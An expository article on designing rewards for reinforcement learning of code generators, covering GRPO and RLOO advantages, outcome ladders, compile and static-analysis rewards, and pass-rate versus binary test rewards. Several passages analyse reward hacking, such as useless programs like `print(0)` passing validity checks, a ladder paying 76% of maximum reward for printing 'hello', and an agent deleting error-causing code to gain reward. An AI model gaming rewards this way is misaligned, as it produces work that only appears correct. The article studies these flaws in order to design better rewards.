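# Reward design for reinforcement learning of code generators from execution

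## How a code generator learns from running its own programs

A code generator is a language model that reads a description of a task and writes a program for it. Reinforcement learning can improve such a model. In this family of training methods, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A computer can score a program by running it. The designer can assign a score to each possible outcome, such as failing to parse, crashing, printing a wrong answer, or passing every test quickly. Nobody has to read the code or write a worked solution for the generator to copy.

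The model being trained is usually called the *policy*, each complete program it writes for a problem is a *rollout*, and the score is the *reward*. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers and sorted rewards by source: tools such as compilers and test suites, similarity to a reference answer, or a learned judge. For writing programs from a description, they recommend execution as the main reward whenever tests are available. A compiler gives the same result for the same program however much the policy has changed, whereas a learned judge may drift.

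### One problem, one update

A code generator might be asked to write a program that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The task comes with four tests, each pairing an input with the correct output: `[3, 1, 2]` should give 2, `[5, 5, 4]` should give 4, `[-1, -5]` should give -5, and `[0, 9, 9, 9]` should give 0.

The policy writes several answers to the same task, which differ because it picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and used 32 questions per update. A script then extracts the program from the surrounding explanation and passes it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little harm. The sandbox parses the program, compiles it if the language requires that, runs it on each test input under a time limit,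 and compares the output with the expected one. It can also record how long the run took. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, describes a sandbox built on a container system that separates the program from the host machine, with firewall rules to block network connections. Running code is slow, so DeepSeek's system executes finished programs while the policy is still writing others.

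All of this has to end in one number per program. The simplest rule is the *binary reward*: 1 if every test passes, 0 otherwise. Suppose that one of four rollouts passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The training algorithm still has to decide how far each program should move the policy, since a pass on a trivial problem means less than a pass on a hard one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, settles this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same problem:

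$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $N$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of rollout $i$. In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets -0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing program more likely and those of the failing programs less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

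More exactly, GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the program's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the time of sampling. Once that ratio has moved past a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the clip removes any further gain, which keeps one batch from dragging the policy too far. The clip matters only if the trainer reuses a batch for several updates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used each batch once, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clip never acted.

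Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a program is right except for one line, the update makes the good lines less likely along with the bad one. Training separates them only over many samples, because the good lines also appear in programs that pass. This is one reason the method needs so many programs. Li and colleagues used 64 problems per update, 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates, or about 786,000 programs for a single training run.

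Two other algorithms are common in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a half-written program, and computes advantages from those predictions. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has no critic. It subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to language models.

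The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and its predictions are difficult because the early lines of an answer often give little indication of how it will end. In *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems at a common default setting but came close to it after tuning, so the case for GRPO is largely that it avoids the memory and compute a critic needs.

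The only real difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. RLOO's advantage equals $\frac{N}{N-1}(r_i - \text{mean})$, which is GRPO's numerator times a constant. With 16 rollouts, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87 under GRPO and 1.0 under RLOO, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1.0 under GRPO and 0.53 under RLOO. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always fails, and equally to those it almost always solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, but notes that removing the division also gives less weight to rare successes on hard problems, which may be some of the most useful data.

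### Copying a written solution instead

Supervised training starts from a correct program that somebody has already written. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early system for training code generators on test results, give the standard loss for a description $D$ and a reference program with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D)$$

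Minimising the supervised loss makes each token of a reference program written by someone else more likely, given the tokens before it. Every program has a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning also adjusts token log-probabilities, but it uses programs the policy generated and weights each one by its advantage, which can be negative.

A model trained only to continue correct programs has had no practice at continuing its own, and Le and colleagues point out that its errors then accumulate as it writes. Training it to copy a reference program also penalises good programs that use a different method. For example, one can find the second-largest value in a list by sorting, or by walking through the list once with two variables. If the reference program sorts, the loss counts every step of the other method as an error. Similarity to a reference is also a weak guide to correctness. When Chen and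 colleagues scored Codex's programs by BLEU, which measures how closely a program's text matches the reference solution, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

Imitation has the advantage of providing a target for every token, even on problems that the policy cannot begin to solve. A reward from execution gives no learning signal until some rollout scores better than the others on the same problem, so in practice the policy must be able to program fairly well before training starts. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero, but started from a large pretrained model.

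### What "without labelled outputs" means

In this kind of training, the policy has no reference program to imitate, but the tests usually still contain labels. People often describe it as learning without labelled outputs, which is accurate only for the programs. The statement that `[5, 5, 4]` should give 4 is a label for the function's behaviour rather than its text, and someone or something had to supply it.

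In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write short Python problems, each with a solution and three tests. Training from execution can discard the solutions, but it still depends on the crowdworkers having written the correct answers in the tests. DeepSeek faced a harder case with 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. It had an earlier model write programs that generate tests, used correct submissions to help remove invalid tests, and then kept the tests that exposed incorrect submissions. The correct submissions thus served as part of the *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is right, rather than as examples to copy.

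Checking whether a program parses, compiles, runs without crashing, and runs fast requires no expected answer, but these checks cannot establish correctness. A function whose whole body is `return 0` parses, never crashes and runs about as fast as a function can, and it happens to pass one of the four tests above.

### When every rollout fails

Now suppose the policy is weaker and all four of its programs for the second-largest task have a bug. The table also gives a *pass-rate reward*, which is the fraction of tests passed.

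| Bug in the program | What the run shows | Tests passed | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage from pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Does not parse | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | -0.96 |
| Misspelled function name | Parses, crashes on every test | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | -0.96 |
| Sorts the list but keeps duplicates | Wrong when the top value repeats | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
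| Starts its running maximum at 0 | Wrong on negative numbers | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.35 |

Under the binary reward, every program scores 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0. Every numerator in the GRPO formula is therefore 0, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update, even though the last program needs only one initial value changed to be correct. A group whose advantages are all zero is called a *degenerate group*. RLOO also gives zero advantages here, and both algorithms do the same when every program passes.

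Degenerate groups are common when a problem is very easy or very hard for the policy. If each rollout passes independently with probability $p$, a group of $N$ is degenerate, meaning all pass or all fail, with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. For 16 rollouts, that probability is 85% when $p$ is 1%, 44% at 5%, nearly zero at 50%, and 85% again at 99%.

In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reports that as training went on, the policy solved more problems on every attempt, so fewer problems in each batch carried any signal and the updates grew noisier. To fix this, the team used *dynamic sampling*, which draws extra problems and discards those whose attempts are all right or all wrong until the batch is full. Adding it to a mathematics run raised the score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain of the changes they listed,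 but they added the changes cumulatively, so the gain might have been different in another order.

Dynamic sampling fills the batch but does little for hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the hardest problems mostly yield no signal and drop out, which leaves training to problems of middling difficulty. It proposes adapting the amount of sampling to each problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies a less obvious drawback. Whenever the policy's success rate is below one half, the filter amplifies the push against wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. On a hard problem, a correct answer nearly always sits in a mixed group, so filtering barely changes its average advantage. Wrong answers sit mostly in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero, so removing those groups makes the average push against the remaining wrong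 answers much stronger. The imbalance becomes extreme as the success rate approaches zero, and the policy then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it happened to produce.

Another solution is a reward with more than two values, since weak models pass a much larger share of tests than of problems. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that a fine-tuned GPT-Neo model passed 10% of tests on average but fully solved only 1.1% of problems. The last column of the table shows that the pass-rate reward restores a learning signal to the dead group. It also gives a wrong program an advantage of +1.35, because GRPO scores each program relative to the others in its group. Researchers disagree about whether such partial credit eventually leads to correct programs.

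### Two things that go by the name of staging

Researchers use "breaking a reward into stages" to mean two different things. An *outcome ladder* is a fixed rule that scores a program by how far it gets, and a *reward schedule* is a plan for changing the rule during training.

The reward ladder is older than today's code models. Seq2SQL, a 2017 system that turned English questions into database queries, gave -2 for an invalid query, -1 for a valid query with the wrong result, and +1 for the correct result. It rewarded execution because the conditions in a query can come in any order, so training on one written order penalises correct queries that use another. Its queries returned the right result 59.4% of the time, against 35.9% for an earlier kind of model, although the execution reward was only one of the changes behind that gain. *CodeRL* later used a ladder with four outcomes for general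 Python programs.

Of the four buggy programs above, a ladder of this kind scores the one with the misspelled name higher than the one with the missing bracket, which a pass-rate reward does not. But the ladder gives the two programs with wrong answers the same score, while the pass rate gives them different scores.

With a reward schedule, the same program can earn different rewards at different points in training. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 of 768 updates and the binary reward for the rest. A program that passed three of four tests would have earned 0.75 at update 200 and 0 at update 300. Masud and colleagues found that most work uses static rewards.

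A fixed ladder is easy to confuse with a schedule because its emphasis can shift during training even though the rule stays the same. Early in training, some rollouts in a group parse and others do not, so the advantages mostly reflect syntax. Once every rollout parses, that rung adds the same amount to every score in the group, subtracting the group mean cancels it, and only the higher rungs still affect the advantages. With a schedule, someone has to decide when to switch, and may get the timing wrong.

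### Measuring the result

Average reward is a poor way to compare two reward designs, since each design defines its own scale. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling $n \geq k$ programs per problem, counting the number $c$ that pass, and averaging this quantity over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

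The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ programs that contain no passing program. If one of ten programs passes and $k$ is 5, half of the selections exclude it, so the estimate is 0.5. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.41 and is too low on average.

The score depends heavily on $k$. Chen and colleagues' models solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. When training uses groups of 16, pass@16 on the training problems is the chance that a group contains at least one success for a binary reward to reinforce.

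Four benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- HumanEval has 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is the set of 974 short crowdworker problems from Austin and colleagues.
- APPS has 10,000 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from coding websites, half for training and half for testing, with 131,777 tests in all.
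- LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests each.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records the release date of every problem, so that an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than the model. A DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier ones were in its training data. Li and colleagues split the collection by date, training on 880 problems released up to early January 2025 and testing on 175 later ones.

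## Rewards for code that parses, compiles and runs

A designer who has no tests, or whose policy fails all of them, can still reward programs for being valid code. A weak policy's programs pass validity checks far more often than they pass tests. But useless programs can also be valid, so the value of the reward depends on whether making more programs valid also makes more of them correct.

### Six checks and the useless programs that pass them

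Suppose the second-largest task now asks for a complete program, which reads the list as input and prints the answer.

| Check | A program passes when | Useless program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | A fixed rule, such as a search for a marked code block, finds code in the policy's answer | A code block containing the words `write code here` |
| Parseable | A parser can arrange the text into a syntax tree under the language's grammar | `answer`, a name that has no value |
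| Compilable | The compiler translates it without reporting an error | `int main() { return 0; }` in C++ |
| Runs without error | It finishes in time on the given inputs, with no crash or uncaught exception | `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing |
| Prints something | It writes at least one character of output | `print(0)` |
| Clean under static analysis | A tool that examines code without running it finds no problem | `print(0)` again, or an empty file |

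The first five checks are roughly ordered, so that passing one implies passing those before it. Static analysis falls outside this order, since a tool may find no problems in a file only because it cannot parse it.

A reward for compiling covers much more in C++ than in Python. A C++ or Java compiler checks names and types as well as grammar, so it rejects a call to a misspelled function. Python's compile step checks little beyond grammar, so the same mistake appears only as a crash when the program runs. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a system called PPOCoder to translate between programming languages. Of its translations from Java to C++, 19.7% failed to compile and 2.8% crashed, whereas from Java to Python, 0.2% failed to compile and 20.1% crashed.

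Rewarding a model only for passing the easiest checks, such as valid syntax, can make its code worse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HumanEval score of one diffusion model, a type that fills in a whole program over several passes, fell from 65% to 49% when syntax alone was rewarded.

### CodeRL's outcome ladder

CodeRL puts compiling, running and passing tests on one scale. Le and colleagues define the reward of a sampled program $W^s$ as

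$$r(W^s) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if it does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it crashes on the tests} \\ -0.3 & \text{if it runs but fails any test} \\ +1.0 & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

Most of the reward range lies between failing a test and passing them all. The steps between the lower rewards look small by comparison, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group, so small differences can still produce large advantages.

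Every failure has a negative reward, so using these values directly would make every failed program less likely, even one better than the policy usually produces. CodeRL avoids this by subtracting a baseline. For each problem, the policy also generates a *greedy* program $W^b$ by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the update uses the difference $r(W^s) - r(W^b)$. If the greedy program crashes, a sample that runs but prints wrong answers gets $-0.3 - (-0.6) = +0.3$, so the update makes it more likely. If the greedy program passes every test, the same sample gets $-1.3$. When both programs get the same reward, the sample contributes nothing to the update, much like a GRPO group in which every sample has the same reward.

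The second addition is a critic that spreads this difference unevenly over the tokens. A single extra space can stop a Python program from compiling, and it makes little sense to blame every token equally for that. CodeRL's critic is a smaller network that reads the task and the program and predicts which of the four outcomes will follow. The gradient of the loss is then approximately

$$-\big(r(W^s) - r(W^b)\big)\sum_t \hat{q}(w_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D)$$

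where $\hat{q}(w_t)$ is the probability that the critic, having read as far as token $t$, gives to the outcome that actually occurred. Suppose a program crashes because of a misspelled function name. If the critic puts 20% on a crash before the name and 90% after it, the later tokens carry 4.5 times the weight of the earlier ones. The weight always lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a token's share of the blame but cannot turn blame into credit. It can also fall heavily on harmless tokens that come after the mistake.

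Le and colleagues first trained the policy on reference programs for up to ten epochs, then froze it and trained the critic on its samples. In the final phase they trained the policy on the supervised loss and the reinforcement learning loss with equal weight. Their ablations on the 5,000 APPS test problems used CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters:

| Training after the supervised warm start | pass@1 |
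|---|---|
| No further training | 2.00% |
| Full method | 2.20% |
| Without the greedy baseline | 1.36% |
| Without the critic, equal weight on every token | 1.62% |
| Without the critic, weights falling steadily along the program | 1.64% |
| Without the supervised loss | 1.64% |
| Supervised loss only | 1.50% |

The full method gained 0.2 percentage points over stopping after the warm start, or about ten problems. Every incomplete version did worse than stopping. The supervised loss probably caused part of that drop, since it lowered the score when used alone, and Le and colleagues suspect it led to overfitting. The baseline still mattered a great deal, since removing it gave the worst result. With another model, GPT-Neo, the full method raised pass@1 from 1.12% to 1.44%. The paper's headline figure of 2.69% also includes a test-time procedure that runs the example tests from the task description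 and has the model revise its programs.

A later measurement casts doubt on even the ladder's small gain over supervised training. Using random sampling, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, measured a pass@1 of 1.30% for both the released CodeRL model and their own model trained on the supervised loss alone. The absolute numbers are not comparable with those in the CodeRL ablations, which used beam search, a method that keeps several likely continuations at each step.

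Fewer of CodeRL's programs failed to compile and more passed the tests, but more also crashed, evidently because some that would otherwise have failed to compile now failed when run. Many of the crashes came from code that handled the test inputs wrongly, for example by expecting the wrong data type.

### Compiling without tests

PPOCoder uses CodeRL's four values when a task has tests. When it does not, the compiler signal $R_{cs}$ is +1 for a program that compiles and -1 for one that does not. This is only one part of the reward, which at the end of a program is

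$$R = R_{cs} + R_{ast} + R_{dfg} - \beta R_{kl}$$

Two of the other terms compare the generated program with a reference program. $R_{ast}$ is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also appear in the generated program, and $R_{dfg}$ is the same share for the reference's data-flow links, which record where each variable's value comes from. The last term penalises the policy for drifting from the initial model, and it also applies at every earlier token.

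The best-known result concerns code completion. Shojaee and colleagues took 50,000 Python functions that compiled, removed the last 25 tokens of each, and trained a 220-million-parameter CodeT5 to restore them. Reinforcement learning with PPOCoder raised the share of completed functions that compiled from 52.14% to 97.68%. The share that matched the original exactly rose from 42.61% to 42.63%, a difference of one function in the test set of 5,000.

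An exact match always compiles, because the originals did, so about 10% of all completions compiled without matching the original before training, and about 55% did afterwards. Nearly all of the gain consists of valid Python that differs from what the programmer wrote. Shojaee and colleagues argue that the policy was not just producing arbitrary code that is easy to compile, and a slight rise in similarity to the original, from 68.5 to 69.2 as measured by character edits, supports this. Some of the new completions may work as well as the originals, since there are many ways to finish a function, but the dataset has no tests to show whether more of the functions worked after training.

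Translation gives better evidence. The training data again had no tests, but Shojaee and colleagues evaluated the translators on a separate benchmark that did, after removing functions that overlapped with the training set. Compile errors fell from 43.2% to 13.3% of translations, and correct translations rose from 31.9% to 56.3%. The source program already supplies the algorithm, so fixing compile errors is often enough to make a translation correct. But many translations that compile are still wrong. From Python to C++, compile errors fell by 26 percentage points, of which about 13 became correct translations and 12 became programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

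The compiler signal accounts for only part of these gains. In an ablation on Java-to-Python translation, the two comparisons with the reference program raised the compilation rate from about 61% for the original model to 87.9% without the compiler signal, and adding that signal raised it to 92.1%. PPOCoder is therefore weak evidence for what a compile-only reward could do where no reference programs exist.

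Nor does the version that compiles more often always solve more problems. Shojaee and colleagues trained several versions on APPS, whose tests allowed the full ladder, and evaluated them on MBPP:

| Reward terms | Programs that compile | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Ladder only | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| Ladder and data-flow match | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| Ladder and syntax-tree match | 90.2% | 18.3% |
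| All three | 96.5% | 26.1% |

The two measures mostly rise together. But the syntax-tree version compiled 15 points more often than the data-flow version and solved fewer problems.

### Languages with little training data

A reward for validity looks most useful in languages that a model has rarely seen, where its algorithm may be right but its syntax wrong. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) reports that training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO raised its scores from 9.2 to 67.8 for translation into Perl, from 26.7 to 76.4 for Lua and from 40.5 to 78.9 for Julia. Across 22,755 translations, compile errors fell from 4,222 to 2,538, which accounted for more than half of the overall improvement. In one case, the original model's Julia translation lacked both the body of the solution and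 the `end` that closes the function. After training, the model wrote the same algorithm in proper Julia.

Scores in other languages changed little. Ada rose from 14.1 to 15.8 and OCaml from 32.0 to 35.1, while Racket fell from 29.5 to 27.0. Low starting scores cannot explain this, since Perl started lower than any of them and improved more.

Supervised fine-tuning may be a more efficient way to fix syntax errors than reinforcement learning. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) trained models for Julia and Ballerina on fewer than 1,000 supervised examples, then used GRPO on about 500 problems with input-output tests. Syntax and compilation errors in Julia fell from 45.9% to 0.6%, apparently during the supervised stage, and did not change during GRPO. A compile reward would then be nearly constant and give GRPO almost no training signal. Direct reinforcement learning can also work on weak models.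 *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) applied GRPO to underrepresented languages such as Prolog, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially could not write working programs reached a pass@4 of 0.20 after 500 steps.

A reward from tests already penalises code that does not compile, since such code passes no tests. A separate compile term adds information only when a group contains no passing program, or when there are no tests. Its value then depends on how often code that compiles is also correct, which can be rare in unfamiliar languages. *SoK* (2026) evaluated language models at source-code recovery, which means turning a compiled program back into readable source. The recovered code compiled 94% of the time for C++, 85% for Fortran and 68% for Rust. For languages other than C, it behaved like the original in only 1% to 13% of cases. One round of repair using compiler messages raised compilation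 to between 94% and 100% for C++, Go, Rust and Fortran, but raised correct behaviour in Rust by only one percentage point. In C++ and Rust, 80% to 88% of cases compiled but had the wrong function signature, so the test harness could not call the functions. The study did not train a model, but a compile-only reward would have given full marks to nearly all of that code.

### Putting the penalty on the faulty line

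An error message usually includes a line number, which CodeRL's ladder discards but RLTF uses. Liu and colleagues sorted Python's errors by hand into three groups. For most errors, including undefined names, bad indexes and wrong types, RLTF penalizes the line given in the message. For timeouts and runaway recursion, it penalizes the whole program, because the fault lies in the overall logic. For indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes, this term applies no penalty, because the message is a poor guide to where the mistake is. RLTF normally penalizes only the line with a syntax error, but it penalizes the whole program if the answer reached the length limit.

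The extra loss for a program of $T$ tokens, with the penalised part running from token $S$ to token $E$, is

$$L_{fine} = -\alpha R_{fine}\sum_{t=S}^{E}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D), \qquad \alpha = \frac{T}{E-S}$$

with $R_{fine} = -0.3$. The factor $\alpha$ keeps the total penalty the same however short the line is. In a program of 100 tokens with a faulty line of 10, $\alpha$ is 10, so each token on the line carries a penalty of 3 and the rest carry none. A penalty on the whole program would put 0.3 on each of the 100 tokens.

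Liu and colleagues added their reward terms one at a time, again using the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 on APPS:

| Loss terms | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30% | 4.68% | 17.80% |
| Plus the outcome ladder | 1.37% | 4.92% | 18.31% |
| Plus the line penalty | 1.41% | 5.10% | 19.32% |
| Plus a term for the fraction of tests passed | 1.45% | 5.21% | 19.92% |

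The line penalty, which they call the largest contributor, contributed most at pass@1000, where it added a full point. At pass@1 it added 0.04 points, less than the ladder did. The size of the penalty hardly mattered. Values from -0.1 to -0.5 all gave a pass@1 between 1.36% and 1.40%, compared with 1.31% for no penalty.

A line penalty works best when the line in the error message is the one with the mistake, as it is for a misspelled name, but the two lines often differ. For example, if a program for the second-largest task keeps only one value on line 3 and asks for the second value on line 4, Python reports an index error on line 4, so the penalty falls there instead of on line 3. Liu and colleagues also note that the method is hard to move to other languages because it relies on sorting Python's errors by hand.

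A more recent design softens the boundary. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained models to write web interfaces in React, a JavaScript library, and penalised each line that the compiler or a code checker flagged. The penalty on a token $d$ lines away is multiplied by

$$\phi(d) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{4}\right)$$

so the neighbouring lines get 75% of it and lines four or more away get none. Every token then has its own advantage, computed against all the tokens in the group, with each rollout counting equally whatever its length. This reached an 80% compilation rate up to 1.9 times faster than ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues advise keeping local penalties small next to the score for the whole program, so that a wrongly blamed line cannot outweigh a good result.

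### Rewards from static analysis

Static analysis tools look for likely faults without running the code. In Python, they can catch some errors that the weak compile step misses, such as undefined names. The reward subtracts a penalty for each problem the tool reports. Yang and colleagues deduct 0.5 for each fatal problem, 0.1 for each error and 0.02 for each warning from ESLint, a checker for JavaScript.

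Ouyang and colleagues compared a static-checking reward with a reward from running tests. On HumanEval, static checking did better for three of the four models they trained, though for one of these the margin was a single problem out of 164. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved five fewer problems than before training with static checking, and five more with the test reward. The training problems were deliberately hard, which made the test reward sparse and so favoured static checking. Static checking had a clearer advantage in training time, which running the tests roughly doubled for the two models that write from left to right.

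A static reward also misses any fault the tool cannot detect. A React component that draws an empty page can compile without ESLint flagging anything. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a model that scores a screenshot of the page, not the code, and penalises faults in layout, colour and legibility.

For an agent that edits existing code in many steps, the natural quantity to reward is the reduction in the number of problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes scoring each step by how it changes the diagnostics from the compiler and the language server, the program that supplies an editor with errors and type information. Part of this reward is *potential-based*, meaning it equals the new state's score minus the old one's. Going from five errors to two would give a reward of 3, and putting the three errors back would give −3, so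 an agent cannot gain reward by breaking code and repairing it. It could still gain reward by deleting the code that caused the errors. Zhang's reward also includes a term for the safety of each edit.

Security is harder to reward, because a static analyzer may raise false alerts and miss real vulnerabilities. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) treats the usefulness of alerts as an open question and shows them to the model while it writes code, but doesn't use them as a reward. The alerts helped most with rules whose violations can be fixed locally.

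### When printing anything earns most of the reward

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined an outcome ladder with a security check. They had looked at why models fail contest problems and found that about 25% of failures printed nothing at all, often because the program computed an answer and never wrote it out. A binary reward treats such a program like gibberish. Their ladder gives 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 according to the fraction of tests passed. The total reward is

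$$R = 0.6\,R_{func} + 0.4\,R_{sec}$$

where $R_{func}$ is the ladder score and $R_{sec}$ is 1 if Bandit, a tool that flags risky Python such as calls to `eval`, finds nothing.

For the second-largest task, with its four tests, the formula gives these rewards to programs that Bandit does not flag:

| Program | Ladder score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses, then crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
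| Computes the right answer but never prints it | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints `hello` | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Prints `0`, which is right for one test | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A program that prints `hello` receives 76% of the maximum reward, more than the program with the missing print statement, which is the near miss the ladder was designed to help. Moving from broken code to a printed constant adds 0.36 to the reward, while a full solution adds only another 0.24 and is far more difficult. Once a policy prints constants, a serious attempt that crashes receives less reward than printing a constant would.

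The security term adds to the problem because code that does not parse, which is harmless in a sense, still collects the full 0.4 for security. Only 45% of the programs from Sijwali and Saha's initial supervised model parsed, but all of the programs counted as clean. In their survey of larger models, the model with the least valid code (20.2%) had the highest share of clean code (99.7%), and the model with the most valid code (83.4%) had the lowest (96.3%).

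Sijwali and Saha's experiment is too small to show whether the reward ladder helped. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and evaluated each version on 20 problems. The best version raised the number of programs that parsed from nine to twelve, while two other PPO runs lowered it to three and five. The headline test success rate of 5% is one problem out of 20, and a program counted as successful if it passed at least one test. No run compared the ladder with a binary reward, and Sijwali and Saha describe the work as a pilot that needs such a comparison.

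The reported average rewards do not fit the ladder either. If 45% of programs parse and all are clean, the average must be at least $0.4 + 0.45 \times 0.12 = 0.454$, but the paper reports 0.40. For the best version, the minimum is 0.472, but the paper reports 0.41. Both reported averages would fit a functional score that counted only the tests passed, so the evaluation may have used a different reward from the one described.

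One remedy is to stop rewarding validity alone. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an execution reward of -1 for any translation that does not compile or passes no tests. Any other translation gets the fraction of tests it passes. Under this rule `hello` would earn no more than gibberish, although `print(0)` would still earn 0.25 on the second-largest task because one of the tests expects 0. However, a group with no passing tests gives no signal from execution, which is the problem ladders are meant to fix. The C-to-Rust system deals with this by training on worked examples first and adding a learned reward for the quality of the model's reasoning.

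## Rewards for passing tests: all or nothing, or by fraction

Programs that do nothing useful can pass validity checks, so most systems base rewards mainly on tests. The designer then has to decide how much reward to give a program that passes only some tests. A policy writes many such programs on problems near the limit of its ability, so their rewards determine much of what it learns from those problems.

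### Two ways to count passed tests

Suppose problem $x$ has $K$ tests. Let $s_k(y)$ equal 1 if program $y$ produces the right output on test $k$ within the time limit, and 0 otherwise. The program's pass rate is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

The pass-rate reward is $r(x,y)$ itself. The binary reward is 1 when $r(x,y) = 1$ and 0 otherwise.

A program that exceeds the time limit fails the test, even if it would eventually have printed the right answer. In controlled experiments comparing the two rewards, Li and colleagues set each program's limit at three times the reference program's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30.

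Both rewards are highest for a policy that always writes correct programs, but they rank imperfect policies differently. Averaged over the policy's programs, they are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{binary}}] = P(s_1 = \dots = s_K = 1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{pass rate}}] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(s_k = 1)$$

The average binary reward is the probability that a program passes every test, which is pass@1 on the training problems. The average pass-rate reward is the mean of the probabilities of passing each test. Suppose every program from one policy fails exactly one of 100 tests, while half the programs from another policy pass every test and the other half fail every test. The first policy never solves the problem, but its pass-rate reward averages 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the second.

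### Giving some tests more weight

The pass rate counts every test equally, although some tests are much easier than others. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, addresses this with a reward modeled on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that awards points for parts of a problem. Several models attempt each problem many times, and the tests are sorted into difficulty levels by how often those attempts pass them. Each level carries a share of the reward. Under the *strict* scheme, a program earns a level's share only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones. Under the *soft* scheme, each level's share is split equally among its tests, and a program earns the portion for each test it passes.

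*RefineRL* (2026) instead makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. A program that passes $k^*$ of the $K$ tests before its first failure gets a reward of $(k^*/K)^2$. Squaring makes each test worth more than the one before it. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 and passing the last adds 0.19.

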